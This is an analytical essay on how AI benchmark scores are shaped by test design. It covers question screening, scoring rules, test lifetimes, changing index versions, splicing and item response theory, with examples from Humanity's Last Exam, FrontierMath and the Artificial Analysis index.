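Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, accepted only questions that current models failed. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics, wrote questions in return for possible co-authorship and a share of a $500,000 prize pool. Several frontier models then tried each question. The organisers kept a question with an exact answer only if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

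Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the models couldn't answer correctly. Human reviewers reduced these to about 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions, with a separate private set to detect models that had merely learned the public ones. Scale AI describes the screening as a difficulty bar for "the current generation of models".

The first scores were accordingly low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, o1 got 8.0%, and o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images, got 13.4%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". The scores were above zero because models answer inconsistently and sometimes solve a question they failed during screening. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues warn against reading small gains near zero as progress.

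When designers keep only the questions a model fails, the number of failed attempts they require strongly affects the first score. Suppose the model's chance of solving a question varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the pool, and a question stays only if k independent attempts all fail. Then 1/(k + 1) of the pool remains, and a fresh attempt by the same model scores 1/(k + 2) on those questions. With no change in ability, the model scores 50% without screening, 33% with one screening attempt per question, 20% with three and 10% with eight.

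Screening can also make a test narrower. If the difficulties in a pool of questions were normally distributed and a perfect filter kept only the hardest 19% (the share of attempts that passed the model screening for Humanity's Last Exam), the remaining questions' difficulties would have less than half the standard deviation of the whole pool. The smaller spread would raise the test's discrimination α, and the test would cover a narrower range of capability. The real pool may instead have had a long tail of extremely hard questions, which would keep the test wide.

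The *Humanity's Last Exam* preprint presented the exam as the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published in *Nature*, omits that word from the same passage. By then GPT-5 had scored 25.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 61.4% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page, so the exam is past the middle of its curve but not saturated.

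### FrontierMath and its tiers

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems, and expert reviewers checked the answers and rated the difficulty. The announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), doesn't mention screening the problems against models. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a guesser should get right less than 1% of the time, so the test's floor is close to zero. None of the six models in the first round solved more than 2% of the problems.

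In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark recalls that people at the launch thought it would be safe for years and that models would not get beyond 5%. Within months, models scored 10% to 25%, and the organisers responded by adding a harder set, Tier 4. The roughly 300 original problems became Tiers 1–3.

Tier 4 had 50 problems, each on the scale of a short research project. Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium to finish the set, and asked each to bring a problem built on a technique from their own research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI as saying that some of the problems might defeat AI "for decades".

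The first results seemed to fit that expectation. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4, or three of the 48 problems Epoch AI kept private. Most leading models scored zero. By May 2026, a team of AI agents called the AI co-mathematician had solved 23 of the 48. Soon afterwards, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

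Those Tier 4 scores come from two versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across the tiers. At the benchmark's launch, a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Some of the later corrections may have been small, but a model could not get credit for a correct solution where the answer key was wrong. Part of the rise from 6% to 88% may therefore come from repairs to the test. The repairs are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, while Fable 5's score corresponds to about 36 correct answers out of 41.

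The AI co-mathematician was also tested under easier conditions than most systems. It had no limit on model calls or on tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), whereas Epoch AI's standard test sets a maximum.

### The scoring rule

The same answers can produce very different curves depending on how they are scored. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives several scores for Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 25% of the problems with the usual token budget and 29% with ten times that budget. When Epoch AI ran it 32 times and counted every problem it solved at least once, the score was 46%. Counting every problem that any model had ever solved raised the total to 57%. That autumn, a chart of the best single run would have put FrontierMath near the start of its steep stretch, while a chart of problems solved at least once would have put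 it past the middle.

Credit for partial work matters at least as much. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If every correct step earns a tenth of a point, the expected score is p. If only a correct final answer counts and one wrong step ruins it, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Score with partial credit | Score for the final answer only |
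|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

With partial credit, most of the improvement seems to come early, but when only the final answer counts, the model appears hopeless until it gets each step right about 80% of the time, and then appears to improve suddenly. FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. This makes sense when software has to do the marking, but it makes the curve start later and rise more steeply.

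### When companies adopt and drop a test

A benchmark enters a joined trend only if people keep publishing scores on it. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They narrowed these to 158, partly by requiring scores from at least three models.

Some former standards had nearly disappeared. Only ten of the 117 models had scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and only four on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 56 on Humanity's Last Exam. But companies don't always drop a saturated test. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, still had scores from 61 models, although the average score, weighted toward stronger models, was about 89%.

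If a company adopts a test only once its models can solve a fair number of the questions, and drops it when they score 85%, its reports leave out the flat bottom and flat top of the curve. Only the steep middle remains, and a chain of steep middles looks straighter than a chain of complete S-curves. The chart may then not show that scores on any test flattened.

Zhu and colleagues score a benchmark's health by combining three measures: how well the benchmark separates models, how much room is left for higher scores and how widely developers of capable models use it. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first. They suggest using this index to find saturated tests, which would become basic checks, and to choose difficult ones for tracking the frontier. This is sensible advice for comparing models, but if everyone followed it, the published record would consist almost entirely of tests whose difficulty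 suited the models of the day.

### Why difficulty follows the models

Questions that two similar models both pass or both fail don't help a customer choose between them. The useful questions are near the limit of what the two models can do, which creates demand for tests built around current models.

Esposito and Zhang put this into a formula. They write a question's power to separate frontier models as

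d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c the frontier's capability. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls off on both sides. The last factor, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become a target for developers. Since questions far from the frontier separate models poorly, anyone paying experts by the question has a strong reason to stay near it.

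Designing a test to separate current models can also leave its questions unevenly spread across difficulty levels. Competing companies often release models with similar capabilities, so suppose the models form two groups with a gap between them. Designers will write many questions suited to each group and few suited to the gap. A small improvement within a group then changes many answers, while a much larger improvement across the gap changes only a few. As a result, the score jumps and stalls even if capability rises evenly.

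Designers also have to think about the models of the next year or two, because a test that saturates at the next release is hardly worth the expense. This pulls α in the other direction, since a test should be wide if it is to last, even though a narrow one separates today's models better.

A joined trend can stay straight through a change of pace if α changes to match, and two pressures on designers could make that happen. When models have been improving quickly, a designer who wants a test to last two years has reason to include much harder questions, which makes the test wider, so it lasts about as long as the previous one. In a slowdown, new models differ so little that only a narrow test can separate them, and models can saturate a narrow test even when they improve slowly. This can happen without any designer trying to produce a straight line. It is uncertain how well the two responses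 cancel a change of pace, and exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

Designers can also widen a test only so far. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, since few people can write and check the hardest ones. If they are right, keeping up with accelerating AI progress will become increasingly expensive. Designers may then settle for narrower tests, which would saturate sooner even if progress did not speed up.

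### Do shorter lifetimes prove acceleration?

A popular argument says that benchmarks used to last for years and now last for months, so AI progress must be accelerating. The logistic formula makes it possible to check this. Let s be the best model's score at launch, v the capability that the frontier gains per year, and 90% the score at which the test goes out of use. The test's lifetime in years is

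T = [ln 9 − ln(s/(1 − s))] / (αv)

Doubling either the rate of progress or α halves a benchmark's lifetime. A higher first score also shortens it, because the test starts closer to the frontier. The table holds progress fixed at 2.2 units a year, the rate at which a test with α = 1 and a first score of 10% lasts two years.

| First score | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
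| 10% | 4.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 30% | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |

The longest benchmark lifetime is about nine times the shortest, even at the same rate of progress. If designers moved from wide tests that start at 1% to narrow ones that start at 30%, progress would appear to accelerate sharply.

On FrontierMath, for example, Tier 4 had a shorter lifetime than Tiers 1–3 because it started later. Scores on Tiers 1–3 took a little over a year and a half to rise from under 2% to 87%, while scores on Tier 4 took about a year to rise from 6% to 88%. The same model, Claude Fable 5, reached both of the higher scores at the same time. Someone who treated the tiers as two successive benchmarks might wrongly conclude that scores rose faster on Tier 4 because progress had sped up.

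Tier 4's curve was also steeper. Around the time Epoch AI decided to make Tier 4, the best models scored between 10% and 25% on Tiers 1–3. Going from there to 87% takes 3.0 to 4.1 units of 1/α, while going from 6.3% to 88% on Tier 4 takes 4.7. The same frontier models were improving on both, so Tier 4's α was probably 1.1 to 1.6 times as high. These figures are rough because Tier 4 has few problems and there were later corrections.

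The difference between FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam is even larger. Over roughly 20 months each, the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 rose by at least 5.8 units of 1/α, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 2.3. Models may have improved faster in mathematics than in the exam's many other subjects. The exam may also cover a wider range of difficulty, and faulty questions may be holding its scores down. It has lasted longer despite its screening and higher first score, so a benchmark's lifetime depends on much more than the general speed of AI progress.

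The historical evidence that benchmark lifetimes keep getting shorter is weaker than the popular argument suggests. In a 2022 study of vision and language benchmarks, Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues already found that a large share quickly approached saturation. SuperGLUE's lifetime of 18 months, starting in 2019, would be quite normal today, when Ho and colleagues put the usual lifetime at one to two years. The definitions differ, since SuperGLUE's period ends when models reach human level rather than a fixed score. Still, a comparison of FrontierMath with a long-lived older test should also include SuperGLUE.

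Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues also found that many benchmarks never came into wide use. A test that few people run can stay unsaturated for years because nobody has tried the latest models on it. Averages based on famous tests leave out such cases and cover the tests that developers work hardest to beat.

Recent benchmarks can also seem to have shorter lifetimes than older ones, because the longer-lasting ones aren't saturated yet. Suppose that in every year since 2022, one fifth of new benchmarks last one year, one fifth two years, and so on up to five. At the end of 2026, all the tests from the start of 2022 are saturated, with an average lifetime of three years. Of the tests from the start of 2025, only those that last one or two years are saturated, with an average of a year and a half. The average has halved, although nothing about the benchmarks or the models has changed. Statisticians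 correct for this by including the unsaturated tests in the calculation, which isn't possible with a list of only saturated benchmarks.

Shorter benchmark lifetimes would be reasonable evidence of acceleration if the benchmarks had similar first scores and similar ranges, and if the calculation included benchmarks still in use. Otherwise, acceleration is one of several possible explanations.

### Tests that designers meant to last

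Many designers would object that they tried to build tests that would last, rather than aiming for the current frontier, and that models overtook them anyway. FrontierMath's organisers asked mathematicians for the hardest problems they could write with checkable answers. Its Tier 4 problems were supposed to last for decades, but the best model solved nearly nine tenths of them within about a year. If experts make a test as hard as they can and models still solve it, it seems perverse to blame the result on an easy test.

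The experts had a good idea of how hard the problems were for people and expected models to take much longer to solve them, so the early results are a strong argument that progress has been fast. They are a weaker argument that progress is accelerating. If designers underestimate the speed of progress by the same proportion every time, models will overtake every test early even at a constant speed. Showing acceleration would require surprises that grow over time, after allowing for how ambitious each test was.

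The forecasts have also varied in accuracy. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but by Lee's figures the best score was still 44.7% in April 2026. Epoch AI projected in October 2025 that models would reach 70% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026, which was close to what happened. People remember the claims about "decades" better than the forecasts that were roughly right.

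What models can now do is a better reason to believe in large gains. Epoch AI wrote in its January 2026 announcement of a set of *FrontierMath* open problems that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems that only top human experts were supposed to be able to solve. This comparison is between the tasks themselves, so it does not depend on the height or slope of any S-curve. It also does not give a rate of progress, because there is no obvious unit for measuring the distance between a school exam and a research problem.

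The newest tests take endogenous difficulty to its limit. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists FrontierMath Erdős, which appeared on 1 September 2026 and contains 68 significant problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Every problem had to be unsolved by people or AI as of August 2026, so the known score at that point was zero by construction. Because the problems had no known solutions, nobody can say in advance how widely their difficulties vary. Designers chose where this curve starts, but they have much less control over its width than with questions whose answers they know.

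## What do multi-benchmark charts and average scores show?

A chart of many benchmarks needs a common scale, because a score of 60% can be excellent on one test and poor on another. The simplest solutions are to rescale every score against human performance or to average the scores.

### Charts with a human reference line

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues, in *Dynabench* (2021), published a widely used chart with one line per benchmark. Each line has the first score at −1 and human performance at 0. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), an update by Kiela and three co-authors, gives the formula:

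height = (X − H) / |S − H|

X is the score to be plotted, H is the human score, and S is the starting score, which is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If models start below people, a score of S is plotted at −1 and a score of H at 0. Every line that reaches human level therefore rises exactly one unit, however hard the test is.

That unit can stand for very different gains in capability. Suppose one test starts at 40% and has a human score of 90%, while another starts at 70% and has a human score of 80%. The chart shows both climbs to the human score at the same height. But if both tests follow logistic curves with the same discrimination α, going from 40% to 90% takes nearly five times as large an increase in capability as going from 70% to 80%.

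A line's average slope from −1 to 0 is one divided by the number of years models took to reach human level, so steeper lines for newer benchmarks mean only that models got there in fewer years. Contextual AI writes that scientists and publications have used the chart to demonstrate accelerating progress, but a higher starting score or a narrower test also shortens the time. By 2023, researchers often tested models with few or no worked examples, which Contextual AI says made the newer curves slightly less steep.

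The chart is better evidence of when, and in what order, models passed human baselines. Kiela and colleagues used those dates to argue that passing a baseline once took decades and now takes a few years. But some of the dates are uncertain. Contextual AI writes that SuperGLUE saturated faster than GLUE, which lasted under a year, whereas Esposito and Zhang say SuperGLUE took 18 months.

The choice of human baseline also affects when models appear to pass humans. For GPQA Diamond, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses 81.2%, the score of expert validators. In *The Shape of the Thing* (2026), a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Wharton management professor Ethan Mollick gives about 70% for graduate students in their own field. In Vals AI's results, models had passed 70% by December 2024 and 81.2% by April 2025.

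Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has a similar chart of 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. It divides each year's best score by the human baseline, so 105% means a score 5% higher than the human one. The lines can start at any level, and each has its own ceiling. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would be 123%. If people score 90% on a test and the best model score improves from 90% to 99%, the line rises only from 100% to 110%, although the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

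The chart does show which kinds of task models mastered first. Models passed the baselines for image classification (ImageNet) and the exams SuperGLUE and MMLU before they reached or approached those for graduate-level science and competition mathematics. At the end of 2025, they were still below the baselines for software engineering and operating a computer.

The makers of a multi-benchmark chart also have to decide which tests to include. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index said that her team had analysed about 50 benchmarks and left some out of the report because scores had barely moved. Leaving them out removes flat tops from the chart, as it does when companies stop reporting saturated tests.

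### Exponential curves on percentage scores

Mollick's post also has charts of scores on four tests over time, with an exponential curve fitted to each. The tests are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the puzzle test Pencil Puzzle Bench, and GDPval, in which experts compare AI models' work with that of professionals. In *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026), a blogger called splained objected that none of the four scores can go above 100%, while an exponential curve keeps rising.

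The GDPval curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days. As splained correctly calculated, it would pass 100% around 21 April. It would reach 110% by late May, which is impossible because the curve shows the percentage of comparisons in which AI matches or beats the professionals.

On GPQA Diamond, the curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and was drawn flat from there. The curve also lay above the scores of the latest eight models. Judging by eye, splained thought a straight line would fit better and a logistic curve better still.

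This can be checked with the six GPQA Diamond scores listed earlier, which rise from 39% in November 2023 to 95.5% in February 2026. The table compares three curves fitted to these scores by least squares, each with two adjustable numbers. The logistic curve runs from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the curve and the scores.

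| Curve | Typical error | Prediction for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 points | 128% |
| Straight line | 4 points | 117% |
| Logistic | 1 point | 99% |

The actual best score by October 2026 was 96.3%. If faulty questions put the real ceiling at 97%, the logistic prediction falls to between 96% and 97%. The exponential curve is too high for the first two scores, too low for the next two and too high for the last two, which is the kind of systematic error splained describes. Six scores is a small sample, but splained is right about the fit.

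splained also concludes that the GPQA Diamond chart, taken at face value, is evidence of "slowing improvement in AI". This does not follow. In the logistic fit above, capability rises at a constant rate of about 0.16 units of 1/α a month. The scores level off because the test runs out of questions that models still get wrong. splained considers this explanation and turns to the other three charts, but those tests have ceilings as well, and their charts have only five, nine and seven models.

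There is a general reason why exponential fits go wrong here. If capability rises by v units a year on a logistic test with no guessing floor, the score s changes at the rate

ds/dt = αv·s(1 − s)

Dividing by s gives the relative growth rate, αv(1 − s). On an exponential curve, this rate would stay constant, but here it falls from 0.9αv at a score of 10% to 0.5αv at 50% and 0.1αv at 90%. A doubling time measured early, when scores are low, is therefore much shorter than one measured later, even though capability rises steadily throughout.

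An exponential can therefore look right while scores are low. When splained wrote, no model had reached 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the fitted curve doubled about every eight months. Lee gives scores of 13.4% at the exam's release in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026, which imply nearly the same doubling time. An exponential curve through those two scores predicts 65% for 1 September 2026, while a straight line predicts 54% and a logistic curve 57%.

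On that date, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a new best score of 59.1% in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the gain came from a change of grader in August, which had raised the older Claude Fable 5 from 53% to 55.5%. Under the previous grader, Fable 5.1 would probably have scored about 57%. A forecast from two scores could be right by luck, but the exponential was already several points too high when the exam was little more than half solved.

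Mollick acknowledged the ceiling, writing that the tests showed few signs of a slowdown "at least until they reach the top possible score". splained also quotes a social media post in which he called the improvement technically logistic. His broader claim that AI is improving exponentially may still be true of some other measure of capability, but these percentage scores can't establish it.

### Averages whose tests change

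Averaging scores across a fixed set of tests makes the S-curve wider but doesn't remove it. Take five tests with α = 1 and difficulties of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. As capability rises from 0 to 8 in steps of two, the average score is 13%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87%, which is close to a straight line. The next step raises it to 97%, and after that it hardly moves.

To keep an average useful, its publisher has to replace saturated tests with harder ones, which lowers the average scores of models that haven't changed. If an index averages ten tests and replaces three on which a model scores 90% with three on which it scores 30%, the model's average falls by 18 points.

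The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of this kind. The blogger datamager noticed that its top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had clearly improved. Artificial Analysis' own announcements give nearly the same scores, with 68 for GPT-5 (*GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025) and 61 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Opus 5*, 2026).

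The two scores come from largely different tests. The August 2025 index had eight tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME, IFBench and AA-LCR. Only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and AA-LCR were still in use in July 2026, when together they made up 32% of the index. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had roughly doubled, from GPT-5's 25% to Opus 5's 53%.

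Readers can follow the top score across versions using the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The figures for the turn of the year come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and the rest come from the company's announcements.

| Date | Version | Top score | Main change since the row above |
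|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 68 | |
| End of 2025 | 3.0 | 73 | New models, two tests added |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 | Three tests replaced, new weights |
| 9 June 2026 | 4.0 | 64.9 | New models |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 | Harder versions of tests, new weights |
| 24 July 2026 | 4.1 | 61 | New models |
| 6 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 | New graders, one test updated |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | 66 | New model |
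| Later in September 2026 | 4.3 | 53 | Harder tests, new weights |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the top score fell by seven points because Artificial Analysis made its index harder, which lowered scores more than new models raised them. New models added about 16 points within versions 4.0 and 4.1, but the switches to those versions took away about 28. The remaining five-point rise, to 73, reflects both new models and new tests.

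Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, contains none of the eight tests from August 2025, although it includes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

Smaller decisions also change the index. Artificial Analysis said that the new graders and updated test in version 4.1.1 changed most models' scores by less than a point, but the scores of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all rose by about two points. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, makes up 15% of the current index. It is scored with an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. An Elo rating has no maximum, so the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1. It says it may change these numbers as models improve.

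Artificial Analysis also chooses when to change its index. In September 2026, it said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, and was now updating it because frontier models were improving so quickly. When the index is made harder more often because progress is faster, its top score is a poor measure of the pace of progress. From August 2025 to September 2026, the top score stayed between 50 and 73.

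Artificial Analysis can reasonably defend this practice. People mostly use the index to choose between current models, and a saturated test doesn't help with that. The company also restates its published scores after a version change, so current scores on its site are comparable with one another. The apparent decline comes from comparing old announcements with new ones. But restating the scores is a drawback for anyone interested in history, because a harder version pushes older models towards the bottom of the scale, where differences between them shrink. Each new version can therefore change the apparent shape of past progress.

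### Splicing old and new versions

Splicing creates one long series by using models that have scores on both versions to convert new scores to the old scale. Suppose model X scores 80 on the old version and 40 on the new one. The splice factor is 80/40, or 2.0, so every new score is doubled. Model Y scores 90 on the old version and 60 on the new one, which gives a factor of 1.5.

A later model, Z, scores 75 on the new version. That converts to 150 with X's factor and 112.5 with Y's, a gain of 60 or 22.5 points over Y's old score of 90. Both converted scores are above the old version's maximum of 100. A straight-line conversion that fits X and Y exactly (half the new score plus 60) gives Z 97.5, a gain of only 7.5 points.

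Statistical offices splice price indices in a similar way when the basket of goods changes. Ratios make sense there because an item whose price doubles costs twice as much, but a model whose benchmark score doubles isn't necessarily twice as capable. The factors differ in this example because Y was near the top of the old version and led X by only 10 points there, while the harder version had room for a 20-point lead. Splicing through a weaker model therefore tends to make later progress look faster.

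The Artificial Analysis index provides real splice factors. The table compares its scores from 1 September 2026 with those in the announcement of version 4.3 later that month.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Splice factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 1.24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 1.30 |

The factors for the three Claude models agree to within rounding, but GPT-5.6 Sol's is higher. A future score of 60 on version 4.3 would become 74 with Opus 5's factor and 78 with Sol's. One reason is that a harder version of the coding test Terminal-Bench replaced the old one. Sol and Opus 5 both scored about 89% on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 49.0% and Sol 39.9%. The old version left little room for such a gap, and the new one may also test somewhat different skills.

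The next change, from version 4.3 to version 5, produced a wider spread of factors. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* page now lists that model at 44, and its page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists 50, apparently also on version 5. If so, the factors are 1.16 for Opus 5 and 1.06 for Fable 5.1. The stronger model has the smaller factor, as in the example of X and Y.

Errors also build up over successive splices. Fable 5.1's score of 66 can be converted to the late-2025 scale in three steps, using Opus 5's scores to link version 4.1.1 to 4.1 (61/63), Fable 5's scores to link 4.1 to 4.0 (64.9/60), and the top scores of 73 and 50 to link 4.0 to 3.0. The result is about 101 on an index that stops at 100. If the top score on version 4.0 was 51, as in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the result is 99. A chart of these converted scores would show strong progress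 where the published scores decline, but its height would depend on the chosen links.

Converting scores to capability before linking the versions can remove the conflict between splice factors. On a logistic curve with no guessing floor, a score s corresponds to a capability ln(s/(1 − s)) units of 1/α above the test's difficulty. X's scores of 80% and 40% become 1.39 and −0.41, and Y's 90% and 60% become 2.20 and 0.41. Both models' scores therefore imply that the new version is 1.79 units harder, which makes Z's 75% on the new version equivalent to 94.7% on the old one. The two estimates match exactly because these numbers fit two logistic curves with the same α. Real tests also require estimating α, which takes scores from many more models.

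## Can a statistical model put all benchmarks on one scale?

Ho and colleagues estimate the discrimination α and difficulty D of every test in a large collection, and the capability C of each AI model. Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on their method. If the estimates are good, it matters much less how wide or narrow designers made each test, because the fit accounts for width.

The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that AI models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. This circularity is harmless as long as enough AI models have taken more than one benchmark.

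### How shared models link two tests

Under the logistic formula, the log-odds of a score, ℓ = ln(s/(1 − s)), equals α(C − D). Suppose models A and B both took tests 1 and 2. Subtracting A's log-odds from B's on the same test removes D, and dividing the result for test 2 by the result for test 1 removes the unknown gap in capability:

α₂/α₁ = [ℓ₂(B) − ℓ₂(A)] / [ℓ₁(B) − ℓ₁(A)]

Suppose A scores 50% on the old test and B scores 90%, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds. If they score 10% and 50% on the new test, the gap is again 2.2, so the two tests have the same α. If they score 25% and 50%, the gap is only 1.1, so the new test's α is half the old one's, and going from 10% to 90% on it takes twice as large a gain in capability. In both cases B scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty equals B's capability. If the old test has α = 1, this is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty.

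No model needs a score on every benchmark. If some models have scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and others have scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 links benchmarks 1 and 3. With M models and B benchmarks, there are M + 2B unknowns, two of which are set by convention.

Ho and colleagues explain that these two conventions are needed because different sets of parameters predict exactly the same scores, which is called an identifiability problem. For example, α(C − D) stays the same if every α is doubled and every C and D is halved, or if 10 is added to every C and D. They solve both problems by using WinoGrande, the old common-sense test, as an anchor and fixing its α at 1 and its D at 0. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 therefore implies a score of about 93% on WinoGrande.

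### The data and the fit

The data set has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources that didn't all test models in the same way. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

They then looked for the 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two fixed for WinoGrande) that made the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They added a penalty with a strength of 0.1. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the version that the index used before its current method:

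sum of squared errors + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × (ΣC² + ΣD² + Σα²)

The penalty is small, but some estimates need it. If every model scores almost zero on a test, raising the test's estimated difficulty always improves the fit a little, so without a penalty the estimate could keep rising forever. The penalty also slightly biases poorly measured values towards zero.

The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted the results by date, frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same estimates also fit a line with a bend in 2024.

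This is much better evidence than a straight line of stacked tests, because each test can add only as much as its estimated width, and those widths vary a lot. At 0.55 units a year, a test as wide as WinoGrande would take eight years to go from 10% to 90%. A test that takes one or two years must have an α four to eight times as high as WinoGrande's.

### Where the three worlds differ

Progress is steady in one of the three worlds, slowing in another and accelerating in the third, but at any given time the best score on the current test is the same in all three. The scores needed to distinguish them are the ones a stacked chart leaves out, those of old models on new tests and new models on old tests. For example, a model from the middle of the first two-year period could be given the second test, and a model from the end of the second period could be given the first.

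| Model and test | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of first period, on second test | 1.2% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| End of second period, on first test | 99.86% | 98.8% | 99.998% |

With exact scores, either row could tell the worlds apart. The first model scores 50% on the first test, and the model at the handover scores 90% on that test and 10% on the second. For this pair, the formula above gives the second test an α equal to the first test's in the steady world, twice as high in the slowing world and half as high in the accelerating one.

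Real scores vary by chance. On a 200-question test, the older model would on average answer 2.4 questions correctly in the steady world, 0.3 in the slowing world and 7.1 in the accelerating one. An analyst who concluded that progress was accelerating whenever the model got five or more right would be wrong about one time in ten in the steady world, and would miss the acceleration about one time in six in the accelerating one. With 2,500 questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, the expected numbers are 30, 3 and 89, so chance is no longer much of a problem.

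Guessing makes the three worlds hard to tell apart. If the second test has four options per question, their scores become 25.9%, 25.1% and 27.7%. On 200 questions, chance typically moves a score in this range by about three points, which is more than the largest gap between the three scores.

A few faulty questions distort the results even more at the top of the scale. On 200 questions, the newer model would make an average of 0.3 mistakes in the steady world, 2.4 in the slowing one and practically none in the accelerating one. If two of the 200 questions have wrong answer keys, every good model misses them, and the newer model's score in the accelerating world falls from 99.998% to 99.0%. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would mistake that for the slowing world's 98.8%. At an error rate like MMLU's, 13 of the 200 questions would be faulty.

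Least squares makes the problem worse because it gives a two-point error near zero the same weight as a two-point error in the middle of the scale. The predictions in Ho and colleagues' fit are typically off by about 10 points (the mean squared error is 0.0098). The difference between scores of 1.2% and 3.6% is small compared with errors of that size, but it can correspond to a large difference in α.

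A test that overlaps with both of the others works far better. Suppose a third test has α = 1 and a difficulty equal to the frontier's capability at the handover. During the second half of the first period, the best score on it rises from 10% to 50% while the best score on the first test rises from 50% to 90%, so an analyst can tell that the two tests have the same α. A model from the middle of the second period then scores 90% on the overlapping test in the steady world, 75% in the slowing world and 98.8% in the accelerating one. On 200 questions, that is 180, 150 or 198 correct answers, and chance typically changes these counts by no more than about six. Recovering the pace of progress therefore depends mostly on having tests that were neither too hard for the older models nor too easy for the newer ones.

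### The index today

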